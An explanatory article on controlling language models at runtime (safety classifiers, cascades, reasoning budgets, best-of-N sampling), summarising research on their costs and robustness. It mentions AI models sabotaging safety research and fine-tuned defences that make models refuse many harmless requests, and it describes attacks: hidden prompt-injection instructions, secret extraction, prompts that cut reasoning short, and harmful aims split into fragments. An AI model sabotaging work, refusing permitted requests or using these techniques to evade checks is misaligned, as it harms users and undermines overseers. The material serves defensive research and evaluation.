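# Controlling AI behaviour at runtime: routing, scheduling and compute budgets as alternatives to retraining

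## Changing a model's behaviour without changing its weights

A runtime measure is any control that an operator applies to an AI model while it is running, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Examples include adding an instruction and screening answers before users see them. The main alternative is further training, which changes the weights so that the model itself behaves more safely. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards "baked into" a model from external ones that act during deployment, and describes layered systems that combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters.

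### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and even a small model can have billions of them. During training, the model makes predictions over an enormous body of text, while an algorithm repeatedly measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After training, the weights stay the same for every request.

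Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data. Developers may supply examples of good answers. They may also reward answers that people rate highly, often using a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers.

In notation adapted from *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a model M with weights θ answers a request x with y = M(x; θ). Safety training replaces θ with new weights, θ′. A runtime measure keeps θ and instead changes the text in x, the way M runs, what happens to y afterwards, or the choice of M. A model is frozen with respect to a method if the method leaves its weights unchanged.

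### From request to answer

Software first joins the whole conversation, including any instructions from the operator, into a single text and splits it into tokens, each about a short word or part of one. The network processes all the tokens of this prompt in a stage called prefill, then produces the answer one token at a time (*Delta Tokenizer*, 2026).

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists the steps a language model takes to produce a token. The network relates each token to the others in its context, and its final layer gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again for the next token, reusing stored results from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole text.

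Because tokens are sampled randomly, the same model can give both safe and unsafe answers to the same request. Each new token takes another run of the network, so longer outputs take more compute. This particularly affects reasoning models, because they write out intermediate steps before their final answer.

### Where an operator can intervene

An operator can control the process at six points. The simplest is the instructions. The operator can add text around the user's message, such as a reminder to refuse certain requests or a few sample refusals. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) counts such methods among the earliest defences of this type. The operator can also set a reasoning budget, which is the number of tokens the model may use for thinking before it answers.

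The software can also draw several answers from the model and keep the one that scores best. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of steering a frozen model and found that this method gave the best results, close to those of fine-tuned models.

An operator can change which parts of a network run by skipping layers or, in models with specialised blocks called experts, by choosing which experts to use. A related technique, activation steering, runs the whole network but adds a correction to the numbers that pass between layers. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, built a version that estimates at each token whether the text is heading towards a harmful ending and applies a correction only when the estimate crosses a threshold. Steering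 can be less precise than it looks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), corrections that appeared safe on standard tests failed on adversarial ones.

A check determines whether a request, an answer or an action may go ahead. A classifier, a smaller automated system built for the purpose, usually does this, but a person can too. A probe is a classifier that needs very little compute and analyses the main model's internal activity instead of its text. For AI agents, which act through software tools, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for human approval before steps with side effects, such as cancelling an order or editing a file.

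The last point of control is the choice of model. An operator may run several models and send each request to whichever suits it. A fallback sends a flagged request to a different model instead of refusing it.

Many of these measures contain trained parts, even though the main model is frozen. The safety classifiers Llama Guard and WildGuard are fine-tuned language models, and the estimate in Karnik and Bansal's method comes from a small network they trained on labelled responses. An operator who adopts a runtime measure may therefore still have to do a good deal of training, though on a much smaller model.

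### Arguments for each approach

Advocates of runtime measures claim that they are quick to change, reversible and adjustable for each request. Speed matters most against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. According to *Safety Context Injection*, retraining is expensive to repeat and may lag behind new jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that reads a written policy each time it runs, so a developer can revise the policy by editing the text. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally. The company often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which is faster than retraining a classifier. However, this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still judge content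 better.

Karnik and Bansal go further, arguing that training shapes a model but provides no safeguard when it answers. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because a trained tendency to refuse affects every answer. But if that tendency fails on an unusual prompt, the weights contain no second safeguard, and an external check might catch the failure.

Training a safeguard into a model's weights has two advantages over adding one at runtime. The trained safeguard need not add computation to a request, and it comes with the model when other people run their own copies, whereas a runtime measure protects only the system that includes it.

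While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the habit spread to answers outside that personality, even though the reward applied only within it. The company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, staff added an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, telling it to avoid mentioning the creatures. They could do this even though the training fix came too late. The instruction was also easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

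Even harmless fine-tuning may also weaken a model's trained safeguards, so that it complies with more harmful requests. In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuned versions of two open models gave harmful responses 19–31% of the time. A classifier matched to each version, running beside the frozen model and diverting harmful prompts to a refusal, reduced this to below 1%. On average, accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 1% of its earlier level. All five advantages therefore need to be tested on particular systems. A measure that is quick to install may take months to tune, and a safeguard with no running cost may still make a model less useful.

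### The cost of a two-stage check

Checking every request adds computation. The usual way to limit this is a cascade, in which a lightweight check runs on every request and a more compute-intensive one runs only on the requests the first check flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection, where a lightweight first layer quickly rejected most negative examples.

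Let c1 be the cost of the first check and c2 the cost of the second, each as a share of the compute that the model spends on an answer. Let e be the share of traffic that the first check escalates. The compute overhead, meaning the extra computation as a share of what the model uses without the safeguard, is then

overhead = c1 + e × c2

Suppose the first check uses 2% of an answer's compute, the second uses 40%, and 5% of traffic reaches the second. The overhead is 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 4%. Running the second check on all traffic would add 40%.

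The same formula applies when the two stages are models that answer questions. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses a cheap model that costs 1 unit per question and a strong one that costs 2.7. If the cheap model handles 80% of questions alone, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54, which is 43% less than always using the strong model.

Either the first or the second stage of a cascade can account for most of its compute. *StepShield* (2026) has a first check that matches text patterns and uses almost no compute, so nearly all the compute goes to the language model that checks about a quarter of agents' steps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a cascade whose first stage uses about a third as much compute as its second and escalates around 10% of traffic. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total, so reducing its compute would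 save more than escalating less often.

The escalated share, e, depends heavily on harmless traffic. In *StepShield*, raising the proportion of misbehaving agents from 1% to 20% moved e only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Operators can also choose to escalate a wider band of uncertain cases, which costs more but misses less, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) notes. A two-stage cascade is cheaper than the second check alone only while e stays below 1 − c1/c2. That limit is 95% in the invented example, but it falls to 67% if the first check costs a third as much as the second. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a cascade that saves money at launch can start losing money unnoticed as its first stage settles fewer cases and e rises.

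This break-even rule does not hold for longer cascades. The same paper gives a counterexample with three models that cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The cheapest settles only 10% of requests, well below the 50% that the two-stage rule requires. But removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units, because the middle model's checker rejects those easy requests and sends them to the most expensive model.

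### Compute and delay

The delay a check causes doesn't depend only on how much compute it uses. Human approval, for example, uses almost no compute but may hold up an agent for hours. A large automated check uses a lot, but users may never notice it if it runs alongside the answer.

OpenAI lets developers choose between blocking and parallel checks. A blocking check finishes before the main model starts, so every user waits for it. A parallel check runs alongside the model and keeps the wait short, but OpenAI points out in its guide to the software that the model may already have spent tokens or used tools by the time the check flags a problem. With a chatbot, this wastes some computation, but an agent may already have deleted a file.

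Cascades reduce the average delay more than the longest delays. *CT0* (2026) reports timings for a security system in which a fast first stage passes selected cases to a slower model. For phishing messages, the first stage passed on only 7 of 1,000 cases, and the mean time fell from 635 milliseconds to 65. For reviews of Java code, it passed on 89 of 251, and the mean fell from 616 milliseconds to 335. The longest delays fell less because escalated cases have to wait for both stages. The cascade finished 95% of code reviews within 877 milliseconds, compared with 951 for the slower model alone.

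### Error rates when danger is rare

A check can fail in two ways. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that it misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) writes them as fractions:

false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless cases

false-negative rate = misses ÷ all dangerous cases

The false-positive and false-negative rates have different denominators, and neither gives the chance that a particular flag is right, which also depends on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a check has a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a false-negative rate of 10%.

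| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

The check raises about 4,090 flags, of which 90, or one in 45, are right. Catching all 100 dangerous requests would barely help, since one flag in 41 would then be right. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% would make about one flag in five right. How much the false alarms matter depends on what follows a flag. If the system refuses flagged requests, it turns away some 4,000 harmless ones. If it sends them to a second check, the false alarms mainly use a little more compute, which is a good reason to build a cascade.

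When sabotage is rare, most of the cases that human reviewers flag can also be false alarms. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. At those rates, if only 1% of cases involved sabotage, 1.6% of flags would be correct. This figure is illustrative because the auditors were told to assume a 50% chance of sabotage and might judge differently if they expected less.

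Published test results can hide the problem, because many test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also calculates how many flags would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of content were harmful. It uses the pessimistic end of each error estimate, which is sensible when samples are small. A check that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

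False-positive rates also change with the traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless messages in one public collection of chatbot conversations, but between 2.0% and 3.6% in another. A rate measured on one product's users may be wrong by a factor of two or three for another product's users.

The false-negative rate is even harder to measure. An operator does not see the dangerous requests that its checks miss, so it has to estimate the rate from attacks it has collected or commissioned, which may differ from those that real attackers choose. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

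## Giving a reasoning model more time to think

An operator can let a reasoning model think for longer by raising its reasoning budget. Many models have an effort setting for this, with levels such as low, medium or high. Raising the budget doesn't require a second model, so it is one of the easiest runtime measures to apply. Operators usually do it to get better answers to hard problems. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that longer reasoning could also make a model harder to attack.

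### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. They wanted an alternative to adversarial training, the standard defence against deliberately misleading inputs. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a model's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even when an attacker alters each input in the most damaging way available:

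minimise over θ the average of [ max over t in T of L(M(t(x); θ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct output, L measures the error and T is the set of alterations the attacker can make. Finding the worst alteration for every example takes a lot of compute. Developers also have to specify T in advance, which they don't have to do when they give a model more time to reason. They can't list every future attack, so they train against the known ones while attackers look for others.

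In each test, an attacker controlled part of the prompt. For the arithmetic tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker wrote the text between them. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. These outcomes are harmless, but the researchers could check them exactly. Another task used prompt injection, in which an attacker diverts a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads. The model had to answer a factual question from a web page where the attacker had planted orders to output a particular word. Further tests covered requests for forbidden help, clear-cut rules from OpenAI's specification, and photographs altered to cause mistakes.

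The researchers varied the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning the model did. Depending on the attack, the attacker could supply more misleading examples, plant more instructions on the page or make more attempts, up to 25. One type of attacker had access to the model's internals and could spend more steps optimising its input. For each combination, the researchers measured how often the attacker got the intended answer.

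On the arithmetic tasks, attackers who tried harder succeeded more often, but for any fixed level of effort, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. However, when the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer times seven, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because a model that barely reasoned could not work out the attacker's answer either. In the web-page test, longer reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings. It also helped against attackers with access to the model's internals on nearly all tasks, although they could still often succeed with enough optimised inputs.

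Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They wrote 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts written for the other four.

| | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
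| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest setting doubled the work of finding a successful prompt and roughly halved the success rate of prompts that had worked elsewhere, but skilled people could still get past it. Most of the improvement against reused prompts came by level 3, so the extra compute at the two highest levels added little protection against them.

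### Where longer reasoning did not help

Attack success did not fall towards zero on ambiguous requests for harmful help. An automated attacker could reword such a request as a general question with no obvious bad intent, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies. The grader counted an answer as harmful if it was useful for the original request, but the policies often allowed the model to answer the reworded one, so longer reasoning would not necessarily lead it to refuse.

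The results for altered photographs were also weaker. A version of o1 that accepts images became more accurate with more reasoning, but many attacks still worked. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attack success on one set of altered images fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning time shown.

Zaremba and colleagues name four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

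1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as the operator's instructions and the text of a web page.
2. Rules exist that state what it may do and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. It knows those rules, either from training or from the prompt.
4. It can apply them to the case in front of it, including cases unlike any in its training.

Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps with the fourth condition. The other three depend on the system's design, on the people who write the rules and on the training. The researchers added no adversarial training for these tasks, but o1 had already gone through safety training, and the tests on forbidden requests relied on the policies it had learned from that training.

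Making safety depend on reasoning also gives attackers a new target. The researchers found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to mislead. The prompt was much less effective on o1-preview. Operators can watch for such attacks with software that counts reasoning tokens and flags unusually short chains of reasoning.

### Budget forcing

OpenAI's paper gives little detail about how the researchers lengthened the reasoning, and outsiders could not examine o1's weights. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, therefore tried a similar experiment on 12 open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. To control the length of reasoning, Wu and colleagues used budget forcing, a technique that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025). It works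 from outside the model:

1. The operator chooses a budget, say 4,000 tokens, and the model starts reasoning.
2. If the model tries to finish early, the software leaves out the marker that would end the reasoning and adds the word "Wait," instead. The model continues from there, because it always predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. When the count reaches 4,000, the software inserts the end marker and the words "Final Answer:", which makes the model answer immediately.

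Wu and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In their prompt-injection test, each prompt contained a main instruction and some data with an unrelated instruction hidden inside. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. In a second test, attackers tried to extract a secret from the operator's instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest.

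The prompts in the injection test explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues think this is the main reason for the improvement, since a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chance to notice the rule and apply it. Larger budgets hardly changed how often the models refused plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused around 70% of them at every budget. Like OpenAI's researchers, Wu and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are often too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help.

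The improvement against prompt injection takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer. With 100 reasoning tokens it produces 600 tokens in total, and with 16,000 it produces 16,500, or 27.5 times as many. If each token takes the same compute and we ignore the compute needed to read the prompt, the overhead is 2,650%, compared with 4% for the hypothetical cascade in the previous section. At 100 tokens per second, the user waits 165 seconds instead of six. Even with the extra compute, QwQ-32B followed about a quarter of the hidden instructions.

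This comparison slightly understates the value of longer reasoning, which also improves answers to difficult questions, whereas adversarial training often makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. An operator who already pays for long reasoning to get better answers receives any extra safety at no additional cost. Other operators can reserve the larger budget for selected tasks. However, the cost of using a large budget to safeguard all traffic is hard to justify.

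### When an attacker can read the reasoning

The results so far are based only on the final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide their models' reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it. A secret in an open model's reasoning has therefore leaked even if the final answer leaves it out.

Wu and colleagues argue that a longer visible chain gives harmful text more chances to appear. Let L be the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose that, as long as no harmful token has appeared yet, the next one has a probability of at least p of being harmful. The probability of at least one harmful token then satisfies

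P(at least one in L tokens) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the bound on the chance of a leak is about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens and about 80% for a chain of 16,000.

The bound depends on p staying above zero throughout the chain. Most of the risk might instead fall in the first few hundred tokens, before the model decides to refuse and writes thousands more with almost no chance of a leak. The total risk would then level off well below 100%. Extending a chain does not remove what has already appeared in it, so the risk cannot fall with length, but the formula alone does not show how fast it rises.

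In their experiments, Wu and colleagues checked only the reasoning for harmful content, not the final answer. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection dropped from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% at 16,000. Its resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%. The models' resistance to harmful requests fell by between 20% and 40%.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does, so a stray mention of the hidden instruction in the reasoning may cause no harm. An attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can copy them from the reasoning.

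Hiding the reasoning does not remove all the risk. Some models can call software tools while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect before the model writes its answer. In a small test, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. This result is only suggestive, because the model had no real tools and wrote its calls as text. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

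### Why longer reasoning may depend on training

In October 2025, McDonald and colleagues tried to explain why o1's reasoning had done so little against altered images. They think extra reasoning can help only if a model understands an attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. They propose that additional compute at runtime protects a model more when its training data more closely resembles the components of the attacked input. If so, models that already have some resistance would gain the most.

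They tested this with three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The original, LLaVA-v1.5, had no adversarial training. In FARE-LLaVA, only the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model, had been fine-tuned on altered pictures. Altered pictures were used in both the initial training of Delta2-LLaVA's encoder and the model's later training on instructions.

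In one experiment, an attacker with full access to the weights adjusted an image step by step until the model named the wrong colour, shape or texture. The defence was an accurate text description of the object, with an instruction to believe it over the image. To use more compute, the researchers repeated the description up to five times, which lengthened the prompt but not the model's reasoning. In a second experiment, the models classified 200 pictures that other researchers had altered in advance, first answering briefly and then after reasoning for up to 500 tokens.

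| Model | Steps needed, no description | Steps needed, description five times | Accuracy on altered images, brief answer | Accuracy on altered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The first experiment supports the hypothesis well. With the repeated description, the attacker needed about one extra step to defeat the untrained model and 38 extra steps to defeat the most heavily trained. The lightly trained FARE-LLaVA gained little here, but the attacker's alterations were much larger than any in its training. When the researchers made the alterations smaller, the repeated description raised the number of steps needed to defeat FARE-LLaVA from 18.8 to 27.2. That fits the idea that an attacked image has to resemble the training data.

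The second experiment is less decisive. Reasoning raised the untrained model's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and that of the other two models by 9.5 and 11. McDonald and colleagues report that only the two larger gains were statistically significant, but the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is just six images out of 200. The untrained model gained 12.5 points on unaltered versions of the pictures, so reasoning clearly helped it less under attack, though it still helped.

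McDonald and colleagues also used budget forcing on InternVL 3.5, a model with 20 billion weights that developers had trained to reason at length. Extending its reasoning to thousands of tokens per image gave it little protection, because reasoning about a misread image can't easily correct the misreading. After they fine-tuned its image encoder on altered pictures, longer reasoning made it considerably more accurate. For an altered photograph of a weevil, the fine-tuned model's reasoning mentioned the beetle's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and described it as absent, and its answer was wrong.

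The InternVL result is the most direct evidence that runtime and training defences depend on each other, because the researchers changed one part of the weights and then measured how well the same runtime defence worked. It also gives operators a practical reason to combine the two, since light fine-tuning followed by moderate reasoning may protect better than very long reasoning alone.

Adversarial training lowered scores on unaltered pictures. With brief answers, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 69.5%, compared with 61.5% for FARE-LLaVA and 62.0% for Delta2-LLaVA. Reasoning raised all three scores but did not close the gap. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training mainly for models with security uses. All their tests involved images, so it is uncertain how far the hypothesis applies to plain-text attacks, which look much more like a language model's ordinary training data.

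### Does reasoning change the decision to refuse?

Longer reasoning had little effect on refusals in experiments by OpenAI and by Wu and colleagues. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer a possible reason: whether the model will refuse is largely determined before it writes any reasoning. They studied four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on thousands of harmful and harmless requests.

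Researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one refused and one answered request, each picked at random, the probe scored the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A similar classifier that used only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The information that predicts refusal appears near the end of prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt.

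A prediction like this could simply mean that many requests are easy to judge. Ri and colleagues therefore tested whether later reasoning could still change the outcome. For each request, they sampled eight chains of reasoning, cut each one off at various points and drew eight final answers from every shortened chain. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, they measured disagreement as

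4q(1 − q)

This measure equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2, about the value for a model that gives the same outcome 95% of the time. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point did not change the pattern.

The early part of the reasoning could still matter, so the researchers also compared the models with reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same usual outcome. Where the outcome changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three became more willing to answer in general, including when they should have refused, while GPT-OSS-20B became more willing to refuse, even when it should have answered.

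The same trade-off appeared when Ri and colleagues tested published defences. SafePath-ZS inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning at runtime, while ThinkSafe and RAPO fine-tune the model. The table shows some of the results. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Model and defence | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no defence | 86.9% | 6.0% |
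| Qwen3-8B, SafePath-ZS (runtime) | 68.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe (fine-tuning) | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, no defence | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafePath-ZS (runtime) | 30.7% | 49.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO (fine-tuning) | 17.7% | 49.9% |

The researchers chose difficult requests, so these rates are much higher than ordinary traffic would produce. Fine-tuning changed the models more than the reminder did, and on Olmo it blocked more harmful requests for about the same number of mistaken refusals. But fine-tuning wasn't reliably better. After fine-tuning with another method, STAR-1, GPT-OSS-20B answered 71.7% of harmful requests, up from 26.5%.

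### Harmful aims spread across a long text

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found a case in which more reasoning clearly helped. They took 100 harmful requests, split each into fragments that did not state the full aim, and scattered the fragments through a long text. They ended the text with a neutral question that required the model to put the facts together. The model could notice the danger only after working out what the fragments meant in combination.

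When a harmful request appeared whole in a text of about 64,000 tokens, 15 models avoided fulfilling it 95% of the time on average. When the request was split into fragments, the average dropped to about 42%. Assembling the pieces was not the models' main difficulty, since GPT-OSS-20B correctly reconstructed 95–100% of harmless aims split up in the same way in texts of the same length.

Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, made it much safer. Given only the fragments, it responded safely 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In the 64,000-token texts, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%, so even at high effort the model fulfilled more than a third of the harmful aims.

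For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, Fu and colleagues also classified what went wrong in texts of about 16,000 tokens.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe responses | Harm not recognised | Warned, but helped anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases where the model had previously failed to recognise the harm. The first increase in effort made the reasoning about six times longer and raised safety by 53 percentage points. The second doubled that length and raised safety by another 16 points. The step to medium effort therefore improved safety much more for the length it added, at least on this test.

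These results can be reconciled with those of Ri and colleagues because the two teams placed the harmful aim differently. A conventional harmful request states its aim, so the network has that information by the end of prefill, and further reasoning adds little. When the aim is scattered across fragments, it becomes clear only once the model has combined them. The model may do this while reasoning, so longer reasoning can produce information it lacked at the start. The same explanation fits the earlier experiments, where more reasoning helped a model apply a clear rule to a complicated input but barely affected its response to an openly harmful request.

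This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test, such as running Ri and colleagues' probe on Fu and colleagues' fragmented requests. If the explanation is right, the probe should be much less accurate at the first reasoning token and improve as the model pieces together the request's aim.

Ri and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more requests of all kinds, and both models in the effort comparison belong to that family. The comparison used only harmful aims, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect general caution. The fall in unrecognised harm suggests that better recognition also contributed, although Fu and colleagues caution that their analysis of the reasoning cannot prove it was the cause.

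Training also helped with scattered aims. Two safety-trained versions of a model with 7 billion weights responded safely to 82% and 55% of the fragmented requests, up from 34% for the original. But they also refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests on a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original.

A model may recognise a risk without acting on it. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that had fallen in. On eight scenes chosen because models often put the person or animal first, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning always correctly identified which side faced the greater damage, but chose the other side 58% of the time. When the researchers added a general rule about putting people or animals before property to four models' reasoning,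 such choices rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. Factual reminders had a much smaller effect. The content of a model's reasoning can therefore matter more than its length.

### Evidence from current models

Few safety results for recent frontier models compare different effort levels while keeping everything else the same. *RT-Safe* (October 2026) does this with a benchmark in which models guide an agent along routes while its surroundings keep changing. GPT-5.6 Sol had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort, its default, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher setting. The test used 36 difficult routes at each setting, so the small difference between medium and the higher setting could be due to chance. Still, in real-time tasks, unlike in chat, the surroundings change while the model reasons, so a better decision may come too late.

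Prompt-injection results for frontier models are now much better than those for the open models of 2025, but they do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a benchmark built from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% against most others. All the models used extended reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain such large differences. Training probably accounts for much of the gap, but the Claude models also ran with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, which passed some requests to an older model.

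OpenAI's recent progress against jailbreaks came with new model weights. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also links the model's greater resistance, including in longer interactions, to new safety training.

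## Drawing several answers and keeping a safe one

An operator can also use extra compute to generate more answers instead of longer reasoning. Sampling is random, so some answers to the same request are safer than others. In best-of-N sampling, the software draws N complete answers from a frozen model, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The method uses only the text of the answers, so it also works on models an operator can reach only through another company's service. But the reward model is itself trained, and its mistakes limit how much the method can achieve.

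### How selection resembles preference training

Developers often use the same kind of reward model for fine-tuning. In preference training, they change the weights to raise the following quantity:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets its weight. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model gives.

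Chittepu and colleagues derive the ideal outcome of this kind of training. It is the original distribution of answers, reweighted by their rewards:

new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a careless answer 80% of the time, with a reward of 0, and a careful one 20% of the time, with a reward of 2. If β is 1, the formula multiplies the careful answer's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 65%. If β is 0.5, the probability rises to 93% instead.

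Best-of-N has a similar effect without changing the weights. The user gets the careless answer only if all N draws are careless, so the user gets the careful answer 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with 16. A larger N therefore works much like a smaller β. The methods differ in that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward would change the result of the formula but not the answer that best-of-N selects.

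### How far best-of-N moves the model

The KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of N, values near 1 are more likely, by a factor of N × u^(N−1). The logarithm of that factor is log N + (N − 1) × log u, and the average of log u for the best of N answers is −1/N. Substituting that average gives the formula. It is exact when no two answers tie, and ties can only make the divergence smaller.

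For N = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For N = 100, it is 3.62. Going from 16 answers to 32 doubles the compute but raises the bound by only about 0.66 nats, so each further step away from the original model takes more compute than the last.

The factor N × u^(N−1) is never larger than N, so best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before. An ideal answer that the model gives once in a million attempts will therefore still almost never appear with N = 16. The same cap limits the damage when the reward model overrates a rare bad answer, though this protection weakens as N grows.

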